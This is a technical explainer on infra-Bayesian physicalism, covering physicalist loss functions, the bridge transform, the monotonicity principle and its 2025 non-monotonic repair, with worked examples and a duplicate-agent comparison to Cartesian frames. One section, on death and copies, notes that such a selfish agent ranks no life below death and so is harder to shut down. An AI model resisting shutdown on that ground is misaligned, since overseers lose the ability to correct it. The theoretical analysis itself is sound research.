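The agent cares about which computations the universe runs and what they output. Every hypothesis describes these computations and outputs, whatever physics it proposes, so the agent can keep its goals when it changes its theory of physics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that all physicalist agents have loss functions of this type, so it is simple to define when two agents have the same goals. Agents with boundaries have loss functions defined on their own actions and observations, so the goals of two agents with different sensors can't be compared directly.

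#### A selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences, so the relevant computations are runs of G. Suppose its ordinary loss L(d) depends on its destiny d, a complete sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed final step. Kosoy and Appel convert this into a physicalist loss as follows:

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha \in X^{y\alpha}} \; \max_{d \,:\, ha \sqsubseteq d} L(d)$$

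X^{yα} is the set of histories that the agent actually experiences, each with the action it takes at the end. For each of these, the agent finds the highest loss among all the destinies d that could continue it. It then takes the lowest of these losses.

For example, suppose an agent's life lasts three days and its loss is the number of cold days. If the universe runs the agent through a warm day and a cold day and then stops, the formula counts the missing day as cold, so the loss is 2. If the universe also runs a copy through two warm days and a cold one, the loss is 1, because the formula takes the lowest loss among the copies. Taking the minimum keeps the loss consistent with the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never increase the loss.

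#### An agent that wants gliders

Kosoy and Appel also consider an agent that wants gliders to appear in the history of a Game of Life grid, a goal that has nothing to do with the agent itself. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours is live, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four steps.

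The relevant program takes the states of a block of cells and computes the state of the middle cell some number of steps later. A piece of a grid's history counts as real if it meets two conditions:

1. For every cell in the piece, the piece also includes all the earlier cells that could have influenced it.
2. The universe runs the program on the earlier cells, and the outputs match the later cells.

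For example, a glider fits into a block of 3 × 3 cells. Everything that could have influenced that block over the previous four steps lies within 5 × 5 cells one step earlier, 7 × 7 two steps earlier, then 9 × 9 and 11 × 11. Together with the original block, that makes 9 + 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 = 285 cell states. If the universe computes how these states follow from one another, this agent counts the glider as existing.

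The loss has the same form as the selfish agent's. For each real piece, the agent assumes the worst about the rest of the grid's history, then takes the piece with the lowest loss.

The definition works for recognizing gliders but is less good for counting them. The program receives the states of cells without their position in the grid, so a single run that produces a glider supplies all the computations for a history with a thousand identical gliders, far enough apart not to interact. That larger piece of history is also real under the definition. An agent that wanted as many gliders as possible would therefore gain nothing by running the same glider again.

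The same method should work for an agent that wants diamonds, because a theory of physics is mathematically similar to a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. Someone first has to choose a theory in which to define "diamond". A chemical definition and a quantum-mechanical one might cover the same objects in our universe but different objects in another, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as a matter of definition. They left open the problem of how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance.

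#### A simulation counts as the real thing

Our universe's basic constituents don't include a Game of Life grid, so any glider here is one that a computer or a person works out. That seems acceptable for gliders, but the same holds for diamonds and people. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent is committed to "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing".

Filan tested this with two universes. One obeys quantum mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a classical world. The other obeys classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a quantum world. If both universes run the same computations, a physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other. It also can't want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if physics is quantum. Kosoy accepts both consequences. She thinks some people will find this objectionable and others will find it liberating, because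 an agent no longer has to worry about whether it lives in a simulation.

The commitment also applies to the agent's own thoughts. If the agent works out in complete detail how a person would suffer, the universe has run that suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose version of the theory allows an agent to object to a computation, counts this as an advantage, because such an agent would use rough estimates instead of detailed simulations. But avoiding bad computations could also keep the agent from learning. The suggested remedy is to let the agent disregard what happens on one trusted computer, which would be an exception to the rule that it doesn't matter where a computation runs.

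Computationalism avoids the need for a translation in every hypothesis, but it does so by ruling out some preferences that people may have. No physicalist loss can express the preference of someone who wants a real forest and would feel cheated by a perfect simulation.

### The loss of a policy, and how well an agent does

With these parts in place, Kosoy and Appel define the loss of a policy π as

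$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi, \zeta) = \left(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) \cap \top_{C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\right)(L)$$

Here ζ is the prior over hypotheses and ⊤_C is the set of all contributions whose weight lies entirely in C. To evaluate a policy, the agent goes through four steps:

1. Apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis and average the results using the prior.
2. Keep only the contributions compatible with π in the fair sense.
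3. Compute the expected loss L under each remaining contribution.
4. Take the largest of these.

The best policy is the one for which this number is smallest.

So far π could be any policy, but an actual agent's code already determines its policy. To evaluate the code itself, Kosoy and Appel define the **physicalist intelligence** of G:

$$g(G) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L_{\text{pol}}(\pi, \zeta) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G^{*}, \zeta)\right]$$

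G* is the policy G actually follows, and ξ is a probability distribution from which we draw a rival policy at random. The formula takes the probability that the rival does at least as well as the agent. If only one rival in 1,024 does, the agent's intelligence is 10, using base-2 logarithms. Each additional point halves that probability.

The loss in this formula can depend on G, the agent's own program. For example, the goal "make me happy" refers to G, whereas "make Alice happy" doesn't. The fair condition also refers to G. So the best policy for one program may not be the best for another, even if both have the same prior and the same kind of goal.

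Kosoy and Appel suggest using simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. This limits an agent's intelligence, because the random draw may pick the agent's own policy, which does as well as the agent. If the agent's code is ℓ bits long, this happens with probability at least roughly 2^(−ℓ), so the agent's intelligence can't be much more than ℓ. An agent that scores a million on this measure must have at least about a million bits of code.

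For the same reason, there is no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI, which no other agent can beat under its prior. An agent with code has finite intelligence, and intelligence isn't defined for an uncomputable agent. Kosoy and Appel expect that, once the theory covers unlimited time, agents can have arbitrarily high finite intelligence. Such an agent could obtain its own code by quining and search through policies until it found one close enough to the best. They listed a proof that such agents exist as future work.

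### Agreement in an ordinary environment

A theory that removes the fixed boundary should still give the right answer when a boundary exists. Kosoy and Appel prove that infra-Bayesian physicalism does this for a selfish agent in an environment with ordinary cause and effect.

In the umbrella example, the agent hears a reliable forecast, which is "rain" with probability 0.3 and "sun" with probability 0.7, and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has a loss of 1, getting wet has a loss of 5, and a sunny day without an umbrella has no loss. If the agent carries its umbrella only when the forecast is "rain", its ordinary expected loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

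To translate this into a physicalist hypothesis, we let the computational universes be the agent's four possible policies and the physical states be the four outcomes. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and the environment gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each policy. Each outcome then reveals part of the policy:

| Outcome | Policies that the outcome leaves open | Input on which the universe runs G |
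|---|---|---|
| **Rain, umbrella** | always carry; carry only if it rains | "rain" |
| **Rain, no umbrella** | never carry; carry only if it is sunny | "rain" |
| **Sun, umbrella** | always carry; carry only if it is sunny | "sun" |
| **Sun, no umbrella** | never carry; carry only if it rains | "sun" |

When it rains, the outcome shows what the agent does in rain but not what it would have done in sunshine. The universe therefore runs G only on the forecast the agent actually hears.

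The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. A destiny leaves open exactly those policies that could have led to it.
2. If a history has a different observation from the actual destiny, some of those policies disagree about what to do next, so the universe doesn't run G on that history. If a history has a different action, all of those policies contradict it.
3. The agent therefore experiences exactly the stages of its actual destiny. The physicalist loss L_phys then equals the ordinary loss L of that destiny.
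4. The fair condition removes every outcome that π would not have led to. In an ordinary environment, any two policies that could lead to a given outcome give it the same probability, so the outcomes that remain have their ordinary weights.

We can check step 4 for the policy of carrying an umbrella only when it rains. If the computational universe is "always carry", the fair condition keeps the rainy outcome and removes the sunny one, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If it is "carry only if it rains", both outcomes remain and the expected loss is again 0.3. The other two computational universes give 0. The largest of the four losses is 0.3, which is also the ordinary answer.

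Kosoy and Appel's Corollary 4.3 states the result for any such environment W, including one with Knightian uncertainty:

$$\left(\mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W) \cap \top_{C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\right)(L_{\text{phys}}) = W(\pi; L)$$

The left side is the physicalist loss of π, and the right side is the ordinary worst-case expected loss of π in W. The physicalist agent therefore chooses the same policy as an agent with a boundary. The result doesn't help us choose between the fair and naive versions, because the naive version, which would keep only the computational universe that equals π, also gives the ordinary loss.

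Their Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent with an external computer that can run other programs. It also requires that these programs not be entangled with G, so that the agent's beliefs about their outputs don't depend on its policy. Kosoy and Appel prove only that the set of other programs the universe runs lies between none of them and all of them. A selfish agent's loss depends only on its own history, which is the same whether the universe runs all of these programs or none.

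The assumption excludes an agent that uses the computer to simulate itself. A physicalist agent should expect to experience that simulation, while an agent with a boundary would treat it as a source of information.

### Where agreement fails

The two theories can also disagree if something in the environment predicts the agent by running its program in a situation that doesn't occur. Suppose a landlord tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks his guest for a payment of 2. If it lands tails, he runs the guest's program on the input "heads, please pay". If the program refuses, he turns off the heating, at a loss of 10 to the guest. The guest's loss in each case is:

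| | Heads | Tails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay, with a boundary** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Refuse, with a boundary** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Pay, selfish physicalist** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Refuse, selfish physicalist** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An infra-Bayesian agent with a boundary pays, because its policy for heads affects what happens on tails. The selfish physicalist refuses, because if the coin lands tails, the universe runs the agent's program twice, once in the cold room and once in the landlord's simulation, where the coin landed heads and the guest kept the money. Both runs count as the agent's experiences, and the best-off copy, the one in the simulation, has a loss of 0.

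Kosoy and Appel call this kind of disagreement an artifact that they would like to avoid. It follows from combining computationalism with selfishness, since an agent that cares only about its own experiences has no reason to disregard simulated ones. They expected that agents with other goals could avoid it, for instance by counting only what happens outside simulations.

They also suggest a way to restore agreement in some cases. In the example, the guest's answer ends the game, so the simulated run is a complete life. If the game continued for several rounds and the landlord stopped the simulation after the answer, L_phys would assign the missing rounds their worst possible loss. The simulated copy might then no longer be the best off, in which case its experience would not determine the loss. This repair depends on the rule that the best-off copy determines the loss. According to *Non-Monotonic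 Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 version allows a selfish agent with several copies to have many other kinds of loss, so the agent no longer has to follow that rule.

### Can an agent with a boundary learn physicalism?

As with AIXI, the obstacle is that an agent with a boundary can express physicalism only by referring to its own source code. If the hypotheses include several copies of the agent, it must also refer to its loss function. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI's source code is infinitely long, which would give physicalism infinite complexity. For a computable agent with a million bits of code, a simplicity prior gives physicalism an initial weight of around 2^(−1,000,000).

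The argument is symmetrical, because translating an ordinary environment into a physicalist hypothesis also requires the agent's source code. An intelligent physicalist therefore finds it just as hard to learn that it has a boundary. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of a hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, which the agent could obtain by quining. References to the code would then add almost nothing to a hypothesis's length, and for selfish agents the two views would start out roughly equal. So the difficulty comes partly from how the prior measures simplicity, not only from the boundary.

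Kosoy used a toy example to illustrate her later qualification that such an agent might find a short version of its own program on an external computer. She asked Filan to imagine that AIXI's computer has a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can run AIXI, but this one can, using a short program. AIXI could then refer to itself through that program and formulate physicalism as a short hypothesis. The example requires a computer that can't exist, and Kosoy said that she and Appel were still somewhat confused about the question.

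If agents with boundaries become physicalists on their own, designers may not need to build physicalism in. Kosoy thinks the theory would still matter for predicting such agents, because they would end up with a very different hypothesis from the one their designers expected.

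## The rule that more computation is never worse, and its 2025 repair

A physicalist agent cares about which programs the universe runs, but in the 2021 theory it can't want a program not to run. Under the monotonicity principle, an agent's loss can never rise because the universe runs more computations. Kosoy told Filan that this was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

### Where the principle comes from

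The bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Suppose the transform allows a contribution that gives weight to a triple (y, α, x), and we replace α with a smaller set α′ that still contains y, so that the physical state reveals more. Each test in the definition deletes the weight of triples in which the replacement s(y) is outside α. With the smaller set, each test deletes at least as much, so what remains is no larger than before. A hypothesis contains every contribution smaller than one it already contains, so the transform allows the new contribution too. We can shrink α until only y is left, and the universe then runs every program under consideration.

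Kosoy and Appel wanted this rule because a finer description of the world may always reveal more programs. Kosoy suggested to Filan that something more fundamental than quantum fields might, for all we know, encode a great many suffering people.

Because the agent judges its options by the worst case, any wish for a program not to run then has no effect on its choices. Suppose an agent has a loss of 10 if the universe runs a simulation of a person in pain, and a further loss of 1 unless it runs a simulation of a child enjoying an ice cream. The agent can press a button that starts both simulations, or leave it alone.

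| | Loss if no simulations are hidden anywhere | Worst case under the bridge transform |
|---|---|---|
| **Press the button** | 10 | 10 |
| **Leave it alone** | 1 | 11 |

If the agent does not press the button, the worst case is that the universe runs the simulation of pain somewhere anyway and the child gets no ice cream. So the agent presses the button.

More generally, Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with loss L behaves exactly as if it had the loss

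$$L_{\max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{y \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(y, \alpha')$$

L_max is the highest loss the agent could have if the universe ran everything that α reveals and possibly more. It can't rise when α shrinks, so it always obeys the monotonicity principle. Requiring losses to obey the principle from the start therefore doesn't change what any agent does.

Kosoy has pointed out that worst-case choice doesn't lead to this result on its own. The agent's hypotheses must also allow that any computation might be running somewhere in the universe, and the agent must not count copies. If every simulation of the person in pain added 10 to the loss, pressing the button would add 10 no matter how many hidden simulations there already were, so the agent wouldn't press it.

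Under physicalism, the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't, so the agent has no way to count identical copies. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy argues for this with the example of two servers that run the same AI in different rooms. They look like two copies, but if we put the servers side by side, or replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, at some point it becomes unclear whether there are two copies or one.

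The agent's pessimism is also lopsided, since it assumes that hidden pain exists and hidden ice cream doesn't. A Bayesian who considered both equally likely would not press the button, unless it was certain the universe already ran both simulations.

### Red rooms and green rooms

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Leaving aside what the agent does in each room, there are four cases, because the universe may run its program on neither room, on one of them or on both. The monotonicity principle requires that

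$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green})$$

$$L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

Seeing neither room must be the worst case and seeing both must be the best. The agent may still prefer either colour to the other.

Suppose the agent dislikes red rooms. Its loss is 5 if it sees neither room, a red room adds 4, and a green room subtracts 3. We can use L_max to find the loss it acts on:

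| | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original loss** | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| **Loss the agent acts on** | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The original loss violates two of the four inequalities, while the loss the agent acts on satisfies all four. A green room is still worth 3 to the agent, but a red room no longer makes any difference.

Many losses satisfy the inequalities. The selfish loss L_phys does so by taking the minimum, which is the loss of the best-off copy. Kosoy noted that a suitable sum over programs would also work, but she and Appel chose the minimum because it seemed less extreme.

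### Death, copies and bad worlds

For a selfish agent, death means that the universe stops running its program on new inputs. By the monotonicity principle, no continuation of its life, however painful, can be worse than death. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. Creating another copy of the agent is also never harmful by the agent's own standards, even if the copy suffers.

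An agent that cares about other things faces the same constraint on a larger scale. The worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Adding a separate world with no connection to ours can never make things worse, whatever happens there, so the agent must rank every world as at least as good as nothing existing.

This conflicts with what many people want. Someone might prefer that a world not exist if it were full of enough suffering, and Kosoy and Appel agreed that this preference seems coherent. They also considered an AI that learns a person's loss function and then follows the nearest version that obeys the principle. They thought the results would be close to what the person wanted in all probable cases, with two kinds of exception.

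One exception is a choice between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. They argued that something must already have gone badly wrong if these are the only options. The other exception is an AI that creates several separate worlds, some good and some bad. It would usually have no incentive to do this, but it might make one world for Alice and another for Bob as a compromise between the two users. Alice's world could then contain atrocities against Bob, which the AI wouldn't count as making the outcome worse.

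Another defence is that an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create something good with the same resources. But this doesn't help when suffering is a by-product of something the agent wants, as with the button. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other ways for things to go wrong.

### The responses of 2021

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses. They found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution didn't require us to be, and it took people many centuries to stop treating human minds as special in the structure of the universe. To describe human preferences, we might then need a theory of agents that have a boundary but live in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might add a rule to each physical hypothesis for predicting which of several copies "I" will turn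 out to be.

Kosoy later formalized a version of this idea. The AI treats its user as special, and each of its hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations. The AI's loss can depend on those actions and observations without obeying the monotonicity principle. But the map is a bridge rule, so hypotheses again become longer, and the AI may come to believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy didn't regard this as a failure of alignment, because the same simulation hypothesis would convince the user.

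The formalism might also have been flawed. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a simple way to avoid the principle, which was to keep only the maximal elements of the bridge transform, those in which the universe runs as few computations as possible. But they warned that the transform would no longer be compatible with refinement, and they expected this to harm the agent's ability to learn.

A more speculative response is that an agent has never experienced its own death, so it must remain uncertain about what follows and give some probability to outcomes in which death is not the end. Such an agent could rank apparent death above the worst possible life and still obey the principle. On this view, people who would rather die than suffer have a prior biased towards not believing in death. This reinterprets their preference as a belief, which seems wrong for someone who wants to die precisely because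 they expect to experience nothing afterwards.

Finally, one could accept the principle and all its consequences. A year later, Kosoy wrote that the conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the formalism, and that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She still considered physicalism her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

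### Ogren's repair

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Kosoy had devised the mathematics and sketched it in a shorter note. The new version keeps only maximal elements and adds the steps needed to make the result a valid hypothesis.

It first defines directly which beliefs about computations are acceptable. A **computationalist hypothesis** is an ultracontribution Λ on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

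$$\operatorname{supp} \Lambda \subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma$$

$$\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\,(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Lambda \subseteq \Lambda \quad \text{for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

The upper condition again requires the actual outputs y to be among those that α leaves open. Under the lower condition, if α leaves other outputs open, the hypothesis must allow those to be the actual ones. For example, a hypothesis can't imply that 7 × 9 = 63 unless 7 × 9 is computed somewhere in the universe, such as in someone's head, on a calculator or by arranging objects in seven rows of nine.

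These conditions also link programs. Suppose a laboratory simulates a storm if and only if a test program outputs 0 instead of 1. The universe must then run the test program too. If α were compatible with both outputs of the test, the hypothesis would have to allow either output with the same α. But α determines whether the universe runs the simulation, so one of the two outputs would contradict the laboratory's rule.

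Every belief about computations that the original bridge transform produces meets these conditions. But so do other beliefs, including some under which the universe certainly doesn't run a particular program. Ogren calls the original operation the **liberal** bridge transform and introduces a **conservative** one, which can produce any computationalist hypothesis. It has four steps:

1. Apply the liberal bridge transform to the physicalist hypothesis.
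2. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if we can't add any weight to it, or move any of its weight to a larger α, without leaving the liberal transform.
3. For each maximal contribution and each function s, replace y with s(y) and delete any weight for which s(y) is outside α.
4. Add all weighted averages and limits of the results, and all smaller contributions.

Step 2 removes the monotonicity principle by discarding contributions in which the universe runs programs that nothing in the hypothesis requires it to run. Steps 3 and 4 ensure that the result is a computationalist hypothesis. Kosoy describes the effect as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

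### The repair with one program

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and an agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which. The agent's loss is 10 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. We can compare a lamp that is always green with one that is green if the output is 0 and red if it is 1.

| | Lamp that is always green | Lamp that displays the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets α under the liberal transform** | {0}, {1}, {0, 1} | {0}, {1} |
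| **Worst-case loss** | 10 | 10 |
| **Sets α under the conservative transform** | {0, 1} | {0}, {1} |
| **Worst-case loss** | 0 | 10 |

For the lamp that is always green, the liberal transform allows every contribution in which α contains the actual output. We can move all the weight from {0} or {1} to {0, 1} without failing a test, because the lamp looks the same for either output. The maximal contributions are therefore those with total weight 1 on pairs in which α is {0, 1}. Step 3 may change the output from 0 to 1 or back, but it doesn't change α. Under the conservative transform, the universe certainly doesn't run the program.

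When the lamp displays the output, neither transform can put weight on {0, 1}, because changing the output alone would then give "output 1, green" or "output 0, red", which the hypothesis excludes. Both transforms therefore agree that the universe runs the program.

An agent that uses the liberal transform is indifferent between the lamps. With the conservative transform, it prefers the lamp that is always green, so its wish for the program not to run affects its choice.

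The conservative transform also changes the result for the noisy lamp in the earlier example. Under the liberal transform, the program may have no effect on the lamp half the time, but the lamp may also reveal the output every time. The conservative transform keeps the first contribution, which is maximal, and excludes the second.

### What the repair keeps and what it costs

If we apply the conservative transform and then ignore α, we still get back the original hypothesis. The transform is also now exactly idempotent, so applying it a second time gives the same belief about computations, without the old allowance for further programs.

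*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proves that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses, and the convex hull of any two, are themselves computationalist hypotheses. According to Kosoy, mixing preserves the 2021 condition on hypotheses, but the other two operations do not. Ogren treats these results as weak evidence that the new definition is natural.

Compatibility with refinement, the property that a more informative hypothesis can only narrow the belief about computations, no longer holds. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample, which we can restate with the lamp that is always green. If the agent is completely uncertain about the program's output, the universe certainly doesn't run the program. If we remove the possibility that the output is 1, the agent knows that it is 0, and the universe certainly does run the program. The narrower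 hypothesis therefore leads to a belief that the broader one ruled out.

A program whose output the agent already knows always counts as run, as it does under the liberal transform. If the agent dislikes the program, knowing its output therefore raises the loss from 0 to 10.

Finer descriptions cause the same problem. Suppose the circuit behind the green lamp contains a memory cell that stores the program's output. A hypothesis that describes only the lamp implies that the universe certainly doesn't run the program, while one that includes the cell implies that it certainly does. The liberal transform avoids this contradiction because it never rules out that a program runs. Kosoy and Appel were therefore right in 2021 that keeping only maximal elements would break compatibility with refinement.

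It is an open question whether this also harms learning. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a limit on what an agent can learn. An agent can learn from evidence that the universe runs a program, but it can't become confident that the universe doesn't run it, because there might always be another memory cell. An agent that uses the conservative transform can be certain that a program isn't running, but this certainty comes from the transform's default assumption, not from evidence. Several proofs about quantum mechanics in the 2021 framework also rely on the monotonicity principle, and Ogren lists the quantum case for further research.

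Ogren also suggests looking for a list of desirable properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, which would give a principled reason to choose between the liberal and conservative versions. The memory cell shows that no such list can include every property one might want. If a transform implies that the universe runs the program when the description includes the cell but doesn't run it when the description omits the cell, the transform can't be compatible with finer descriptions.

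## One agent and its duplicate, worked in both formalisms

An agent and its exact duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each chooses 0 or 1. This gives four possible worlds, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the agent's choice and the second is the duplicate's. The two formalisms differ on whether the agent can affect what the duplicate chooses, and this example is small enough to work through completely in both. The example and its calculations are original to this report.

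### Two frames for the same four worlds

Someone who expects the duplicate to do whatever the agent does could draw a joint frame, with two rows and one column:

| | The duplicate matches |
|---|---|
| **0** | 00 |
| **1** | 11 |

Someone who thinks of the duplicate as part of the environment would draw a separate frame instead:

| | The duplicate chooses 0 | The duplicate chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
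| **0** | 00 | 01 |
| **1** | 10 | 11 |

In the joint frame, the agent controls every set that contains exactly one of 00 and 11. Either world can be combined with any subset of {01, 10}, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 controllable sets. One of them is {00, 10}, the set of worlds in which the duplicate chooses 0, so the agent controls the duplicate's choice just as it controls its own. In the separate frame, it controls only {00, 01} and {10, 11}, which concern its own choice. There is no morphism between the two frames in either direction, so the theory doesn't rank one agent above the other.

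Both frames come from a larger one, in which the agent and the duplicate form a team with four options, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the environment has only one. Committing the team to rows 00 and 11 gives the joint frame, and externalizing the duplicate's choice gives the separate frame. The agent in each frame is therefore a subagent of the team by the definitions of Garrabrant and colleagues. As with the two matrices for Newcomb's problem, the theory gives no reason to prefer either frame.

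A modeller who is unsure could let each column be a way for the duplicate to respond:

| | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies the agent | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 00 | 01 | 00 | 01 |
| **1** | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Keeping only the "copies" column gives the joint frame, and keeping only the first two columns gives the separate one, so the disagreement is about which columns belong in the matrix. If the duplicate normally copies the agent but a rare fault can make it stick at 0 or 1, we have to keep all three columns, and the agent again controls only {00, 01} and {10, 11}. The other six of the joint frame's eight controllable sets are lost however rare the fault is, because a frame has no probabilities.

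### The same case as physicalist hypotheses

Let G be the agent's program, and suppose that the two rooms look the same, so that the relevant computation is G's output on a single input. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about this output, and the physical states are the four worlds. Here are three possible hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | World if G outputs 0 | World if G outputs 1 | Does the universe run G? |
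|---|---|---|---|
| **Both bodies run G** | 00 | 11 | Certainly |
| **The duplicate tosses a fair coin** | 00 or 01, half each | 10 or 11, half each | Certainly |
| **Both bodies toss fair coins** | Each world a quarter | Each world a quarter | Perhaps not |

The agent evaluates "what if G outputs 0?" by keeping only the contributions in which G outputs 0. Under the first hypothesis, only 00 remains, so the duplicate also chooses 0. Under the second, the duplicate still chooses each digit with probability one half. The universe still runs G, because the agent's own digit depends on it. Under the third, nothing physical depends on G. The 2021 bridge transform then allows the agent to be absent, and the 2025 version implies that it is certainly absent, even though two bodies are choosing digits.

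If the rooms have different colours and both bodies run G, the agent's policy has to cover two inputs, so it has four policies, which lead to the four worlds. This matches the team frame. A duplicate with the same code but different experiences therefore gives the agent more control than one with the same experiences.

The choice of hypothesis can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent is selfish, sees its own loss at the end, and has the following losses:

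| | The duplicate chooses 0 | The duplicate chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 5 |
| **1** | 0 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by choosing 1 whatever the other does, but both do better if both choose 0 than if both choose 1. In the separate frame, the agent should choose 1, which has the lower loss in each column. In the joint frame, it should choose 0, which has a loss of 2 instead of 4.

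A physicalist agent weighs the hypotheses. If it gives probability p to "both bodies run G" and 1 − p to "the duplicate tosses a coin", its expected losses are

$$\text{choose 0: } 2p + 3.5(1-p), \qquad \text{choose 1: } 4p + 2(1-p)$$

Choosing 0 is better if p is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. If the agent and the duplicate matched in ten earlier rounds, that would be evidence for shared code, because the result has probability 1 under shared code and 1/1,024 under coin tosses.

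Each hypothesis therefore specifies whether the duplicate's choice follows the agent's, which leaves open how much weight each hypothesis deserves. The 2021 theory uses these weights but doesn't determine them without a defined simplicity prior. The four-column frame could give the same numbers if we assigned probability p to "copies" and split the rest equally between "always 0" and "always 1", but it has no way to derive those columns from a description of the two bodies.

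### A guarantee is a worst-case value of 1

The two theories share some mathematics, because both are concerned with what an agent can secure against every possibility. Let A be a non-empty set of policies, E a non-empty set of deterministic environments, and a·e the complete history that results from policy a in environment e. For a set S of histories, the indicator function 1_S equals 1 on histories in S and 0 on all others. Then

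$$S \text{ is ensurable} \iff \max_{a \in A}\, \min_{e \in E}\, 1_S(a \cdot e) = 1$$

For a given policy a, the minimum is 1 exactly when a·e is in S for every environment e, that is, when the whole row for a lies inside S. The maximum is therefore 1 exactly when some row lies inside S, which is the definition of ensurable. Applying the same argument to the complement of S gives preventability.

The right-hand side is the value that an infra-Bayesian agent with a fixed boundary can guarantee if its utility is 1_S and its only hypothesis contains every environment in E. As with the farmer's forecasts, adding mixtures of these environments doesn't change the minimum.

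Worst-case values also distinguish between sets that aren't ensurable. In the separate frame, the agent can't ensure that the two choices match, and either fixed choice has a worst-case value of 0. But if the agent chooses by tossing a coin that the environment can't predict, the choices match with probability one half whatever the duplicate does. Randomizing can't raise the value to 1 for a set that isn't ensurable, because a value of 1 requires every row the agent might use to lie inside the set.

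Observability has no such translation. Suppose the agent sees the duplicate's choice before making its own. It then has four options:

| | The duplicate chooses 0 | The duplicate chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always 0** | 00 | 01 |
| **Always 1** | 10 | 11 |
| **Copy** | 00 | 11 |
| **Do the opposite** | 10 | 01 |

The duplicate's choice is observable here. If we swap the two entries in the row for "always 1", so that it reads 11, 10, and ignore the column labels, every row still contains the same worlds. The agent's best fixed option therefore guarantees the same value as before for any utility function on worlds. But the first column now contains both 00 and 11, so the duplicate's choice varies within the column and is no longer observable. We therefore can't determine what the agent observes from the guaranteed values.

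Game theorists have long used the idea behind the equivalence under names such as α-effectiveness. *Monotone bargaining is Nash-solvable* (Gurvich and Koshevoy, 2017) uses it to study tight tables, where for every set of outcomes, either one player can force an outcome inside the set or the other can force one outside it. The table for the separate frame isn't tight, because neither side can force a match or a mismatch.

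*Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) restates an older theorem that a two-player table is tight exactly when it has an equilibrium without randomizing for every choice of payoffs. To show that a table can lack one if it isn't tight, the proof labels each outcome a win (+1) or a loss (−1) for the first player, which is an indicator function on a different scale.

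Nobody appears to have published the equivalence as a statement about Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy has come closest. She defined an "ambidistribution", which can represent the best worst-case expected value of every utility function in a two-player game. She noted that the function from the players' strategies to outcomes can be seen as a Cartesian frame, and suggested exploring the connection. The equivalence above is the special case in which the utility function is an indicator function and the value is 1.

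### Is agency a matter of description or of fact?

In Garrabrant's theory, there is no fact about whether the example contains one agent, two agents or a team. Each is a way to divide up the same worlds. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar view on philosophical grounds. It starts from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to them. It argues that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice by whoever describes it.

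For the boundary, they cite a learning program that uses a neural network. We can count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and the best policy can change with this choice. For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, which one could describe as wanting 20°. Their "reference frame" is broader than a Cartesian frame because it includes standards for what counts as a goal and as adaptation. They leave open how to choose a reference frame, but suggest that a good one might help to predict or explain the system.

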